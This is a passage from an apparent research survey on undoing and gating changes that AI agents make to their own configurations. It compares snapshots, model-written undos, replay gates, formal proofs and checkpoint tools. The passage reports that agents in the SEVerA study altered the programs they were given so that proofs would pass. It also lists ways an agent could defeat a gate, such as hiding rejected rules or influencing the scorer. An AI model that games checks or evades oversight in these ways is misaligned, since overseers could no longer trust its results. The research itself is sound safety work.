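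With the rich set of operations and a vague diagnosis, the model repaired 142 of the 143 failures that could not be repaired before. It also repaired 38 of the other 48, the same number as with the narrow set and a detailed diagnosis. This complicates the paper's explanation for those 48, that the model did not know which entries to restore, because it repaired just as many without the extra information. Counting these repairs, 461 of the 478 useful changes ended with an approved undo, leaving 17 without one.

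With the rich set, a more detailed diagnosis reduced gpt-oss-120b's repairs from 180 to 167. In some of the lost cases, the model split the repair up badly or restored things in the wrong order. In others, it saved too much and overwrote good state when restoring. The decline did not replicate on a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, which attempted 96 of the same tasks. Its repairs with the rich set rose from 53 to 64 when the diagnosis was detailed.

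Both main effects appeared on the second model, Qwen3.8-27B, but the benefit of the rich set was much smaller. With a vague diagnosis, Qwen3.8-27B repaired 18 of the 48 failures that needed the rich set, while gpt-oss-120b repaired 47. The replication also required answers in a fixed format, which may account for some of the difference. Still, gpt-oss-120b's near-perfect score is weak evidence that any capable model can write an undo once it has the right operations.

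### Testing an undo on more states

A further experiment varied the amount of testing. It used 300 new tasks, the rich set of operations and a common pool of 100 hidden states, and this time the model received no information about its hidden results. With two development states, 179 undos passed development testing, but 30 of those (16.8%) failed on the hidden states. With 20 development states, 105 passed, and none of those failed on the hidden states.

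The stricter testing also rejected good undos. The share of tasks that ended with an undo passing both stages fell from 49.7% to 35.0%. Development testing rejected any undo that failed even one of 20 trials, so an undo that works from 96% of states had about a 56% chance of being rejected. Of the undos rejected under the strictest condition, 47 would have met the hidden standard. The problem was clearest for event listeners, where none of the 50 undos passed development testing but 32 met the hidden standard.

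The variety of the development states mattered as well as their number. With ten varied states, 6.0% of approvals were false, compared with 11.6% with ten narrowly chosen ones. Even a result of no false approvals among 105 is consistent with a true rate of almost 3%, at 95% confidence.

With ten varied development states, the same number as in the main experiment, 126 of the 300 fresh tasks (42.0%) ended with an accepted undo, down from 461 of 600 (76.8%). Some of the drop may come from the larger hidden test and the lack of feedback from it, and the tasks may have been harder. But even under strict development testing with 20 states, only 6 of 50 undos for processing steps met the hidden standard, whereas repairs in the main experiment had fixed at least 71 of 75.

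### Snapshots did better

The tests so far measured whether an undo works immediately after a change. In practice, operators often discover a bad change after other people or agents have made good ones. Sah and colleagues therefore used the 300 fresh tasks for a second comparison. They applied the agent's change, then a later legitimate change, and then tried to undo only the first. A method succeeded only if it removed the effects of the first change, kept those of the second and disturbed nothing else.

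| Method | Later edit to a different part | Later edit to the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of the whole harness | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Snapshot of the affected parts only | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Model-written undo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The snapshot of the whole harness failed every time because restoring it erased the later change. It would still suit a test environment where nothing worth keeping has happened since the first change. The snapshot of the affected parts saved only the entries that the first change touched, so it could be restored without disturbing the rest of the harness.

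Model-written undo succeeded in no task where this smaller snapshot failed. The snapshot succeeded where model-written undo failed in 57 tasks when the later edit was to a different part and in 28 when it was to the same part. The snapshot also needed less storage, about 178 bytes on average against 394. Restoring it was slightly faster, though both methods took a small fraction of a millisecond. Those timings exclude writing the undo, which took two to three model calls per task. Sah and colleagues accept that the snapshot is the stronger method for state that software can save and write back directly.

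### Undoing one change after later ones

Both methods did much worse when the later edit changed a different entry in the same structure, such as another item in the same processing chain. In the rate-limiter example, writing back the saved chain removes the limiter but also erases the caching step added later.

A model-written undo that restores the saved chain has the same problem, because its witness contains the same old steps. The witness does not record whether the agent or someone else made each later change. Settings are easier to restore because each has its own entry, so restoring one need not affect the others. That probably explains why about half the snapshots still worked.

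The round-trip condition misses this kind of failure. Call the agent's change m₁ and the later one m₂. If the two are independent, undoing m₁ should leave the state that would exist if only m₂ had happened:

u₁(m₂(m₁(s)), w₁(s)) ≃ m₂(s)

Here w₁(s) is the witness saved before the agent's change, and u₁ is the undo. Restoring the saved chain satisfies the round-trip condition when nothing else has changed, but it fails this condition. Sometimes the right-hand side makes no sense. If m₁ installed a tool and m₂ changed that tool's time limit, the second change can't sensibly be kept without the first, so the operator has to undo both, keep both or write a correction.

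Waghmare and Sufi (2026) show in *Can You Undo It?* that an undo can destroy later work and still appear correct. In one of their tests, an agent created a database table and someone else later added a row. Deleting the table erased that row but returned the database to its original state, so the undo would have passed a check that compared only the original and final states. In another test, a contributor added a commit, which is a saved set of changes, after the agent's commit in Git, a tool for tracking versions of files. The standard undo moved back one commit, which removed the contributor's commit from the current version and left the agent's in place.

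A three-way merge can avoid some of this damage. It compares the file from before the agent's edit, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only what the agent changed. Waghmare and Sufi tested it on four variants of a text file. When a later edit was in a separate paragraph, the merge in all four removed the agent's edit and kept the later work. Restoring the whole file erased the later work every time. When both edits were to the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged, so a person would have to decide.

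These tests were small, and the writers took turns, so the tests do not show what happens when two agents edit at the same time. A text merge also compares only wording, so two paragraphs of a prompt can merge cleanly even if the later one refers to an instruction that the undo removes. Someone still has to test the merged configuration, because that combination may never have run before.

Stopping when changes conflict is safer than guessing, but an undo verified on the day of the change can then be unusable a month later. A gate could reduce this problem by retesting each undo whenever a later change touches the same part of the configuration. It could also require the agent to make changes in small, separately named entries. Neither measure helps when one change depends on another.

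### What is left for model-written undo

The case for having a model write the undo is weak when software can save and restore the state. The snapshot was more reliable in the direct comparison, and the mechanical program found an undo for 191 of the 197 failures, while the model's best result was 180. The second comparison favours the program, which had access to the complete starting state and the hidden tests. Still, the program's method is simple, and its result suggests that software could derive most such undos directly from the list of operations in a change.

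The released EvoUndo software also relies on saved state. According to Sah and colleagues' package description, it restores the recorded earlier state by fixed rules rather than asking a model to work out how to reverse a change. It blocks an undo if later dependent changes conflict with it. These are the developers' own claims, which the experiments with model-written undos do not test.

An experiment at Uniphore, a company with a platform for building agents, shows how much rollback depends on the saved copy. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) edited the prompt of a simulated airline service agent, then reversed the edit in two ways. They measured how many tasks had the same outcome, success or failure, as before the edit. Even without an edit, about 5% of outcomes differed between runs because the agent and the simulated customer behaved partly at random. When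 they reversed the edit by restoring the saved prompt, outcomes differed at that same rate.

When a model had to write the reversal without a saved copy, the agent did not fully return to its old behaviour. In three such attempts, the share of matching outcomes averaged 16 percentage points below the level expected from chance variation. The task in EvoUndo is different because the model can use a witness. The result shows in practice the earlier proof's implication that once an edit has overwritten a prompt, a model can only guess at the lost text. Wang and Qi's platform therefore requires human approval for any change whose old version nobody has kept.

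Saving the original prompt did not undo what the agent had already done under the edited one. While active, the edits changed the outcomes of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, some for better and some for worse. For a real airline, those outcomes could include cancelled bookings.

Model-written undo would be most useful where no snapshot can restore the old state. For example, an agent may need to close a network connection that it opened during the change, cancel an order or reverse a payment. Sah and colleagues designed EvoUndo partly for state that software cannot save and write back, but they have not shown that it beats other methods for such state. Their preprint reports tests of two models in an in-memory simulation, with no outside services. The same team ran the replication on the second model, so the results still lack an independent test.

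*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark by the same four researchers, simulated an outside service that carries out a request but whose reply never reaches the agent, so the agent does not know whether, for example, a payment went through. Simply retrying led to a correct recovery in 42.8% of the trials that the agent could complete when nothing went wrong. A restricted version of EvoUndo managed 43.9%, a difference well within the range of chance.

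That version could not query the service and had no reverse operations for it, so the result is not a fair test of the full system. But it identifies a limit that better undo programs would not remove. A local log can show that the agent sent a payment request, but not that the service acted on it. A more effective method attached a unique key to each request, which lets a service recognise a repeat and ignore it. Recovery was perfect on the three tasks whose services supported these keys, but only 53.5% overall, because most of the services did not support them.

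According to *POLAR* (2026), the SagaLLM system has a model write a compensating action for each step of a task in advance, and runs those actions in reverse order if the task fails. There is little evidence that this works reliably. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) reports failures when running SagaLLM's published code, which had to be modified before it could be used in a comparison.

Agents seem to do even worse when they have to improvise a recovery after something goes wrong. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its graphical interface and asked them to return the software to an earlier state. Even the strongest agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had limited success, and the best open-source model averaged below 1%. None of the general-purpose models recovered completely, but explicit recovery strategies helped them most, which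 suggests that they had some ability they did not use unprompted.

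## Experiments in testing changes before they take effect

A saved copy lets an operator reverse a bad change, but only after someone has noticed the damage. A gate that catches the change earlier prevents some of that damage. Researchers have tried two kinds of gate. One runs the changed agent on known cases, and the other requires a proof that the agent's behaviour meets a written condition. These methods test whether a change is acceptable but don't show that it can be undone.

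### Replaying old cases

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a gate for agents that write their own rules. Their software scores the agent's work after every turn and posts a notice if the scores stall or drop. If a closer check then finds a faulty step, the software also saves the session as a test case. The agent can then review what happened and write a rule, such as an instruction to verify the target path before any destructive action. The rules are text files outside the model, whose weights stay fixed. The agent cannot edit the gate, the scoring or the saved cases.

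To test a rule, the gate reruns up to three saved sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected cases, in which something had worked. It scores each rerun from 0 to 1 on measures such as task completion and correct use of tools. The rule passes if its target measure rises by at least 0.05 on one or more of the failed sessions and no measure falls by 0.05 or more on any rerun.

A new rule can already influence the agent's behaviour during its trial, so the gate only determines whether the rule is kept. This does no harm on a benchmark, but an agent handling real payments could follow a bad rule for a session before the gate rejects it. If rules had to be tested before activation, the replay would have to finish in a test environment first.

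The experiment compared the same agent with and without this system in 16 matched pairs. It used four models: Claude Sonnet 5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6 from OpenAI. The tasks came from three benchmark families. AppWorld's tasks span several applications, Terminal-Bench's use the command line, and τ²-bench's simulate customer service for an airline and a retailer. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate accepted 1,244 (54%).

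Replay accepted 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 172 did not improve the failure that prompted them. The other 211 (55%) did improve it but detectably damaged something that had worked, in one case lowering task completion by 0.60. A gate that tested only whether a rule improved its original failure would have accepted all 211, which make up a third of the 631 rules that would pass that test.

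That third could be an underestimate, because the gate checks so few protected cases. If a rule damages one in ten working cases, a check of two randomly chosen cases will miss the damage 81% of the time. The gate also collects far too little evidence for most changes. It reruns at most five sessions, while the earlier calculation gave about 2,400 cases for a margin of 0.05.

It could also be an overestimate, because agents and scorers vary from run to run. A full round compares about 20 scores, four measures for each of five sessions. If each score had an independent 5% chance of dropping by 0.05 through luck, the gate would reject a harmless rule about 64% of the time. The 5% is illustrative, since Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict. Sessions enter the store because something in them went wrong, so a "protected" case may be the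 part of a flawed session that went well.

### Rules accepted on weaker evidence

When replay was unavailable or inconclusive, the gate used a weaker trial. The agent followed the rule for three more sessions, and the gate accepted the rule if the failure stopped or became at least five percentage points less frequent. This trial had no protected cases, so it could not detect harm. If there was no record of how often the failure had happened before, the gate set the earlier rate at 100%, so a rule could pass if just one of the three sessions was free of the failure. In that situation, a useless rule aimed at a failure that occurs in half of all sessions would pass 87.5% of the time.

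On Terminal-Bench, where replaying a case would mean rebuilding the whole task environment, the gate accepted all 70 rules the agents proposed. Across all benchmarks, Tayebati and colleagues attribute every verdict not made by replay to the weaker trial. By that count, 824 of the 1,244 accepted rules were accepted through the weaker trial. The exact split is uncertain, because their separate log of validation activity shows a larger role for replay, at 58% to 92% of the activity in each run outside Terminal-Bench.

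The average task-completion score rose in all 16 pairs, by between 0.004 and 0.146. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for only two of these gains, 0.022 on AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.032 on the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 5. Even if the system had no effect, about one of the 16 intervals would exclude zero by chance. The consistent direction is harder to attribute to chance, although the pairs share tasks and a single random seed.

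Even a real gain would not show that the gate caused it, because the agent also received notices about its failures and wrote rules in response, which might have helped without any gate. To separate the two effects, the experiment would need a third version of the agent that keeps every rule it writes. Tayebati and colleagues call this the main missing comparison. Their system also raised the total cost by 72% and made tasks take roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long, mostly because the agent had to wait for scoring.

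Rules that are harmless individually can still do harm together. On AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna, the system's advantage over the plain agent fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the run to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules, all of which had passed the gate, grew from 13 to 70. A further safeguard replayed all the saved cases under the current rules, but it was designed to detect drops of at least 0.05 on individual cases, and this decline was small and spread over many tasks. The decline did not appear in every run, and Tayebati and colleagues cannot tell whether the rules conflicted or competed for the model's attention.

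Undoing this kind of decline is awkward because no single rule causes it. An operator could restore the rule files from an earlier date, but that would also remove the good rules written since. Finding the harmful combination among 70 rules would take many more tests.

Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent does not try to defeat the gate. An agent that tried to defeat it could keep a rejected lesson somewhere the gate does not control, influence the scorer, or write a rule whose harm none of the scores measure.

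### Keeping changes by benchmark score

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the population of self-modifying coding agents described earlier, applies a simpler test, running each modified agent on a benchmark and using the score to decide what to keep. According to Tayebati and colleagues' comparison of related systems, neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor STOP, an earlier program that rewrites its own harness code, requires a new version to still solve the tasks that the old one solved.

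A total score can hide losses of this kind. An agent that improves from 50 to 55 tasks out of 100 may have gained 15 and lost 10. An operator could find these losses in the same results by comparing the two versions task by task. Some of the apparent losses would be random variation, so the operator would have to rerun the tasks whose results changed. The losses matter more when someone deploys the winning version than during the search, which runs offline and affects no users.

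The score also omits anything the benchmark does not test. An agent may get full marks on a coding benchmark even if it has stopped asking for permission before deleting files or can no longer load its previous configuration. Pu and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues showing that the scores used to accept updates can rise while correctness on an outside measure falls. They add that if an agent can also edit the evaluation criteria, a higher score may mean only that the test has changed.

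### Tests that pass for the wrong reasons

Replay and benchmark scores are only as reliable as the tests behind them, and a test for a configuration change is easy to get wrong. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of checking whether a machine has numpy, a widely used Python package. The obvious test is to run the command that loads numpy, but that command also succeeds if the current directory contains a file called numpy.py, even if the package isn't installed.

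Another of their examples concerns scripts that set an environment variable, a named value that programs on a machine can read. Some scripts written by language models replaced any line in the settings file that began with the variable's name. If the variable is called "key", a line that sets a variable called "keys" also matches, and the script may overwrite it. A test that checks only "key" would still pass, and an undo that saved only the old value of "key" would not restore "keys".

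A language model used for scoring can introduce its own errors. During development, Tayebati and colleagues found that their model judges were marking agents down for reading notices and rules, which the system was designed to allow. The judges faulted these harmless steps in about 14% of their sampled explanations. New instructions to the judges cut the share to 0.17%.

Agents can also pass a test by changing what it tests. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker. Each agent received a program and had to add annotations that help the checker prove the program correct. Some agents instead made the proof easier by altering the program, for instance by giving a variable a different starting value.

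On DafnyBench, a set of 760 such programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone produced programs that passed the checker 71.1% of the time, or 68.7% excluding programs it had altered. A self-improving agent with no hard rule against alterations passed 84.8% of the time, or 79.2% without the altered programs. Nearly a quarter of its apparent gain over Sonnet 4.5 alone therefore came from altering the programs. The remedy was a simple software check that compares the program before and after and rejects any difference other than an annotation.

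### Proof in place of tests

That comparison is one of the conditions Banerjee and colleagues build into SEVerA, a system in which a language model writes an agent and a proof checker examines it before use. The user supplies a specification, a formal statement of what the agent must always do:

for every input x, if Φ(x) holds, then Ψ(x, f(x)) holds

Here f is the agent, Φ describes the valid inputs and Ψ describes the acceptable outputs. In the Dafny task, Φ requires the input to be a readable program, and Ψ requires the output to be the same program with only annotations added. The specification does not require the annotations to work. SEVerA treats working annotations as a goal to pursue as far as possible, and measures success with an ordinary score.

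Nobody can prove what a language model will answer, so SEVerA puts a wrapper around each call to one. The wrapper checks the answer against a condition and, if it fails, asks the model again with a note of what was wrong. After five failures, it runs a fallback, a simple program that SEVerA has already proved will meet the condition. In the Dafny task, the fallback returns the original program unchanged. Every answer the wrapper returns has passed the check or come from the fallback, so it meets the condition whatever the model's weights are.

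The guarantee also does not depend on the wording of the prompt inside the wrapper. An agent could rewrite that prompt without a new proof, as long as the code that builds it still runs and finishes, but a change to the control code around the wrapper would require one. This suggests that self-modifying agents could, in practice, edit prompts often and with little overhead, while sending edits to control code back to the proof checker.

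The table compares SEVerA with and without its specification. "Violations" are outputs that break the specification, and the last column shows how often the full system used the fallback.

| Task | Success without specification | Violations without specification | Success with specification | Violations with specification | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny (proof hints) | 84.8% | 5.1% | 97.0% | 0% | 5.1% |
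| DafnyBench (proof hints) | 79.2% | 7.9% | 89.1% | 0% | 7.9% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 49.4% | 10.3% | 53.6% | 0% | 15.6% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 44.7% | 25.5% | 52.6% | 0% | 21.6% |

The zeros follow from the proof, and the tests only confirm them. The higher success rates rest on ordinary testing, sometimes with few cases. The airline test has 38 tasks, excluding training tasks and examples, so the gain there is three tasks. In another experiment, on finding formulas that fit noisy data, SEVerA produced a verified program in 33 of 35 cases. It returned nothing in the other two because it found no program it could verify.

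An agent that never breaks the rules can still be of little use. With the specification in force, the airline agent failed almost half of its customers' requests. The fallback keeps the agent within the rules, but used alone it succeeded in only about 5% of the customer-service tasks. It is a small safe state prepared in advance, in the sense used earlier, and an agent that enters it for one call in five loses much of its usefulness.

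On the customer-service tasks, a checker taken from an existing agent, Agent-C, examines each tool call before it runs and blocks any that break company policy. The hand-built Agent-C also had no violations but succeeded less often (39.4% on the airline tasks). The checker blocks violations in both systems, and the proof adds assurance that a program newly written by a model cannot bypass it, which is important when the agent can rewrite its own control code.

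The guarantee also depends on things that SEVerA assumes are correct, including the user's checkers, the software that translates the finished agent from Dafny into Python, and the axioms, which are statements the proof can use without proving them. One of the published axioms is that for any real number x up to 1, raising x to a higher power never gives a larger result. This is false for x = −1, because (−1)² is 1 and (−1)¹ is −1. The error probably does no damage in the example, where x is never negative, but a proof that relied on this axiom elsewhere could be worthless. Banerjee and colleagues say that verifying the axioms is outside the scope of their system.

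### Checking scripts that configure machines

Councilman and colleagues apply proof to a problem closer to an agent's edits of its own settings. Their system, Astrogator, checks scripts in Ansible, a language that administrators use to configure computers by installing software, creating users and editing files. The specification is a formal query that resembles English, such as "create virtual environment with python="3.10" in /user/home/venv". A person who cannot read Ansible can still check whether the query describes the intended result.

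Astrogator translates the query and the script into a simple model of the machine, which records which items exist and what properties they have. It then works through the script using symbols instead of specific values, so that one pass covers many starting states. Finally, it compares the outcome with the query. A hand-built store of facts fills in details the user may not know, such as that the numpy package is called python3-numpy on Debian, a version of Linux.

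The researchers asked six language models to write ten scripts for each of 21 tasks, for a total of 1,260. They ran the scripts on virtual machines, restoring each machine from a snapshot between runs, and found that 334 were correct. Astrogator accepted 277 of those (83%) and rejected the other 57, mostly because its store of facts allowed only one right answer where several would work. It also accepted 70 of the 926 incorrect scripts (8%).

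Councilman and colleagues report that 79.8% of the accepted scripts were correct, so about one approval in five was wrong. This error rate is much higher than 8% because most of the scripts checked were incorrect. If half had been correct, about 92% of the same checker's approvals would have been right. The scripts came from GPT-4 and five small open models, and current models would probably write correct scripts more often.

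One task accounts for 49 of the 70 false approvals. The instruction was to copy a file to a new location on the remote machine, but the models wrote scripts that copied it from the administrator's computer. Astrogator accepted the scripts because they would work if that computer happened to hold a file with the right contents. Without this task, about 93% of approvals would have been correct.

Most false approvals depended on an unstated assumption of this sort, such as that a certain user already existed. Astrogator lists the assumptions in its output, so a careful user could have rejected those scripts, but the experiment counted every script that satisfied the query as approved. Seven other scripts did something nobody had asked for. For example, one task was to create a file only if it did not already exist, but some scripts always overwrote the file. The query specified what should happen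 but did not forbid anything else, so the verifier approved the extra action. This is a serious weakness in a check meant to support rollback, because nobody will have thought to save a copy of an overwritten file that the query never mentioned.

### Who writes the specification

A common objection to proof is that it only shifts the difficulty to writing a correct specification. A checker can confirm that an agent meets its specification, but if the specification is wrong, the agent will be wrong too. The false approvals of scripts with unwanted extra actions are examples, since those scripts did satisfy the query.

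Councilman and colleagues accept much of the objection. In their view, no method can avoid it, because only the user knows what the user wants. Tests have the same weakness, since someone has to choose them too. They propose making the specification readable enough for the user to check, and asking the user about any choices it leaves open. This is reasonable but untested, since the researchers wrote all the formal queries themselves and no users took part in the evaluation. It remains unknown whether people would spot a subtly wrong query, especially one that a model had written for them.

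Banerjee and colleagues specify only the minimum that must hold for every input and use scores to measure the quality of the work. A short list of prohibitions is easier to get right than a full description of good customer service. Their planning model also writes conditions for individual calls, but these cannot weaken the overall requirement, because the checker must still prove that the whole agent meets the user's specification.

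*TrustedCode* (2026) takes a riskier approach. A language model translates Python code into a program with a formal specification, and if the proof fails, the same model receives the error log and revises what it wrote. The model might then make the proof succeed by weakening the specification instead of fixing the code. When an agent asks for permission to change itself, someone else has to write the specification, for the same reason that the agent must not control the gate.

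The objection is weakest when the property to prove is reversibility. Each useful change needs its own specification, but the same specification can cover every undo. It requires that the affected parts match the record afterwards and that nothing else is different. One team could write it once for all the simple edits in a harness, and others could examine it over time. They would still have to agree on which state it covers.

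## Studies of the rollback tools that agents now use

Developers of rollback tools have made very different choices about which state an undo should cover. In August 2026, Wu and colleagues examined 12 tools that save and restore an agent's state, and tested five of them in detail. In the failures they found, the saved copies were intact, but restoring all of them could still leave the agent in a state that no uninterrupted run could have reached.

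### Three recovery boundaries

LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents, save their own records, such as the conversation and the steps still to run. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, and Cline, a coding agent, save the files of the project they are working on. E2B provides isolated cloud machines for agents to work in and can save a whole machine, including its memory and running programs.

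| Tool | What it saves | When it saves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, steps still to run | After each round of steps | Files and running programs |
| CrewAI | Task progress and outputs, agents' memory, the crew's configuration | By default, when a task finishes | Files and running programs |
| Hermes | Project files | Before file edits and recognised destructive commands | Most of the conversation, running programs, files over 10 MB |
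| Cline | Project files, each copy linked to a point in the task history | After file edits and terminal commands | Running programs, files outside the project |
| E2B | The disk and memory of one isolated machine | When the developer's code requests it | Everything outside that machine |

The tools also differ in what happens after a restoration. LangGraph reruns every later step, including calls to models and tools, while CrewAI skips any task that the saved copy lists as finished. Hermes restores the files and removes only the latest turn of the conversation. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. E2B starts a new machine from the snapshot.

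Developers built these tools to resume interrupted work or discard bad edits, so none of the five treats an agent's whole configuration as one unit. Whether a rollback restores the original version of a prompt the agent has rewritten depends on where the agent keeps that prompt. Hermes or Cline would restore a prompt in a project file but not one stored elsewhere on the machine. E2B would restore a harness that runs inside the saved machine but not one that runs elsewhere and only sends commands to it, as many do. Before relying on any of these tools, a reviewer would have to locate every part of the configuration and check that the tool saves it.

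A wider boundary also has drawbacks. Saving a whole machine takes more time and storage than saving a few files, although newer systems reduce both by saving only what has changed. Restoring everything also erases good work done since the save, as the whole-harness snapshot did in the EvoUndo comparison.

### How a correct restoration can go wrong

Wu and colleagues describe five types of failure. In the simplest, the tool does not save something the agent needs. Suppose an agent checks a deployment file, and the tool records that the check passed but does not save the file itself. The machine then crashes, and the file is recreated from its original template. The agent resumes with a record of a passed check and may deploy a file that nobody has checked.

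Saving both the conversation and the files doesn't help if the restored copies come from different moments. An agent might fix a bug, run the tests and note in the conversation that they passed. If the user then restores the files from before the fix but keeps the conversation, the agent still has the note that the tests passed, but the bug is back in the files. This can happen in Cline because it has separate options for restoring the files and the conversation.

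The outside world can also change after the tool saves its copy, so a copy that was correct when saved may be wrong when restored. For example, an agent may have stored a list of employees who should receive certain documents. If one of them leaves the company and the agent then rolls back, the old list returns and the next document goes to a former employee.

Randomness causes another type of failure. Suppose a release agent runs a random sample of a large test suite, finds a defect, and crashes before saving the result. After the rollback, the agent draws a different sample, misses the defect, and releases the software. Both test runs were valid, but the rollback replaced a failure with a pass, and each further rollback would give the software another chance to pass.

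Finally, a rollback can remove the record of something the agent did outside the boundary. For example, an agent requests a new access key from a cloud service and crashes before recording it. After the rollback, it requests and receives a second key, while the first remains active and untracked.

A round-trip test that compared only the restored state with the saved copy would pass in all five cases. To catch these failures, the test would have to check whether the restored state is still consistent with everything the tool did not restore. Wu and colleagues also built three working attacks, which show that someone can cause these failures on purpose.

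### How often it happened

Wu and colleagues measured how common the failures are by running each of the five tools on 347 tasks, for a total of 1,735 runs. The command-line tasks came from TerminalBench, and the database, system administration and simulated household tasks came from AgentBench. After each run, they restored one randomly chosen saved copy and reran the later steps where necessary. The table gives the share of each tool's runs in which they confirmed each type of failure.

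| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed state not saved | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% | 67% |
| Copies from different moments | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| Outside world has changed | 29% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% | 11% |
| Different result on rerun | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% | 68% |
| Unrecorded outside effect | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | under 1% | 2% |

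E2B had neither of the two failures that concern the agent's internal state, because its snapshots capture disk and memory at the same moment. LangGraph and CrewAI also never combined copies from different moments, because each saves its own records at a single point. Hermes and Cline combined copies from different moments in about 70% of runs. They save more than LangGraph and CrewAI do, but they do not always restore the files and the conversation together.

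Wu and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking. The tools save at different times. E2B has no automatic schedule, so they took a snapshot after every completed tool call, and a developer who saved less often could get different results. CrewAI's zero for changes in the outside world is also hard to interpret. The researchers attribute it to CrewAI saving at the start of a task, but elsewhere they describe CrewAI as saving when a task finishes.

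The percentages mostly measure how often harm could occur, rather than how often it did. A difference counted if it involved anything that could make the task fail or change its outcome. For the reruns, the researchers repeated the later steps three times and looked for a different path, but many different paths are equally good. The figure for outside effects is low because few of the benchmark tasks do anything lasting outside the test machine. An agent that sends invoices all day would have many more chances to send the same one twice.

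Vague wording made some of the failures more likely. Across all the runs, saved state contained 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on outside conditions, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". After a rollback, "now" refers to a different time. Similarly, a standing instruction in a configuration to use "the latest version" of a package can produce different behaviour even after an exact restoration, so an agent should record the version number instead.

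### Actions outside the boundary

An agent can record a payment before or after making it. If it crashes between the two steps, recording beforehand risks no payment, and recording afterwards risks a second one. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows involving payments, messages and changes to resources, forcing a failure between the steps each time. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted first and in 93 when it recorded first. Such crashes may be rare, but changing the order does not remove the risk.

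UndoBench, the benchmark that simulates lost replies, supports the same conclusion. In Sah and colleagues' main study, agents completed 83.5% of trials when nothing went wrong. After a lost reply, they recovered in only 46.7% of the trials that they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying duplicated an outside effect in 53% of all trials, and in every trial on five workflows whose services had no protection against repeats.

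The choice of framework made almost no difference. Agents recovered in 46.5% of these trials with LangGraph and 47.0% with a simpler loop that called tools directly. The main study used two small open models, but tests with commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault. The timing of the fault mattered much more. A retry was safe if the connection failed before the service had done anything, but when the service failed partway through a change, retries, unique request keys and a local log all did badly on the workflows tested.

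Unique keys can also fail when a language model writes the requests. The survey *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that after a restoration, the agent may write a slightly different request, which the service then treats as new. To prevent this, the software could save the exact request and its key somewhere the rollback does not affect, and resend that copy.

The survey describes two other designs. Cordon holds an agent's outgoing actions in an outbox and checks them together before releasing any. An outbox suits the period before deployment, but it delays every action. Planarian takes snapshots of local state and records a compensating action for each remote change, to run during a rollback. Compensation works after an action has gone out, but it can also fail. For instance, the reply to a refund request can get lost, just as the reply to the original payment did.

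### Undo combined with limits on damage

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *GoEX* that agents need an undo where one is possible and a limit on damage where it is not. They reasoned that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to read the code that will perform it. Their system therefore lets the agent act first, and a person then decides whether to keep or reverse the result. With a gate before activation, the check comes first. Acting first is reasonable only if the undo works or the worst outcome is tolerable.

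GoEX can undo an action in two ways. The first uses ordinary versioning software. It uses Git for files, and for a database it leaves the transaction open until the user commits or cancels the change. In the second, a language model writes a reverse action. Patil and colleagues say that versioning gives guarantees that model-written reverse actions cannot, but is slower. For example, a database user may have to wait while someone else's transaction stays open.

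For databases and files, GoEX tests a model-written undo in an isolated container, an early form of the round-trip test. The model also writes the test. For a database, it generates a small test database because copying the real one would take a lot of resources. If the model missed a linked table when writing the undo, it could easily leave the same table out of the test.

For calls to web services, GoEX keeps a table that pairs each action with its reverse. When a kind of call has no entry, the model proposes a reverse call, and GoEX records whether it worked. This is meant to limit the model to one mistake per kind of call. That may be acceptable for a chat message, but a single mistake with a payment can be expensive. Developers can also fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions they know how to reverse.

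When an action can't be undone, as with a sent email, GoEX limits what the agent can reach. For example, if the user asks to send a Slack message, the agent gets credentials for Slack but not for the user's bank. The published version chooses the credentials with a simple search for the service's name in the user's request. The paper describes a design and reports no measurements of how often its undos or access limits work.

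Later systems differ mainly in how they find the compensating action. SagaLLM uses a language model, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises because the model may invent an operation that does not work. RAC instead keeps a log of the agent's actions and uses it to choose the compensating actions. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a more cautious design that records whether each action can be rolled back but performs no compensation on outside services. Any compensation in this design needs its own authorisation, which is sensible because a compensating action such as a refund also moves money.

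### Agents that repair cloud services

An agent that tries to repair a failing cloud service can make the failure worse. *STRATUS*, published in 2025, describes a group of agents that detect, diagnose and repair such failures under a rule called transactional no-regression. If a repair doesn't work, the system undoes it and tries another, so failed repairs don't accumulate. In the paper's experiments, undoing and retrying was essential for solving the complex problems.

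*AOI* (2026), which presents a rival system, argues that STRATUS causes safety problems by tying reasoning too closely to execution. AOI divides the work among agents with different permissions. One observes but cannot run commands, another investigates but cannot change anything, and a third can run only commands on an approved list.

*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) restricts the actions themselves. Each action has a type that tells a small trusted program how to recover from it:

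- A restartable action can run again without further effect.
- A reversible action has a fixed inverse, as when the system adds three copies of a service and later removes three.
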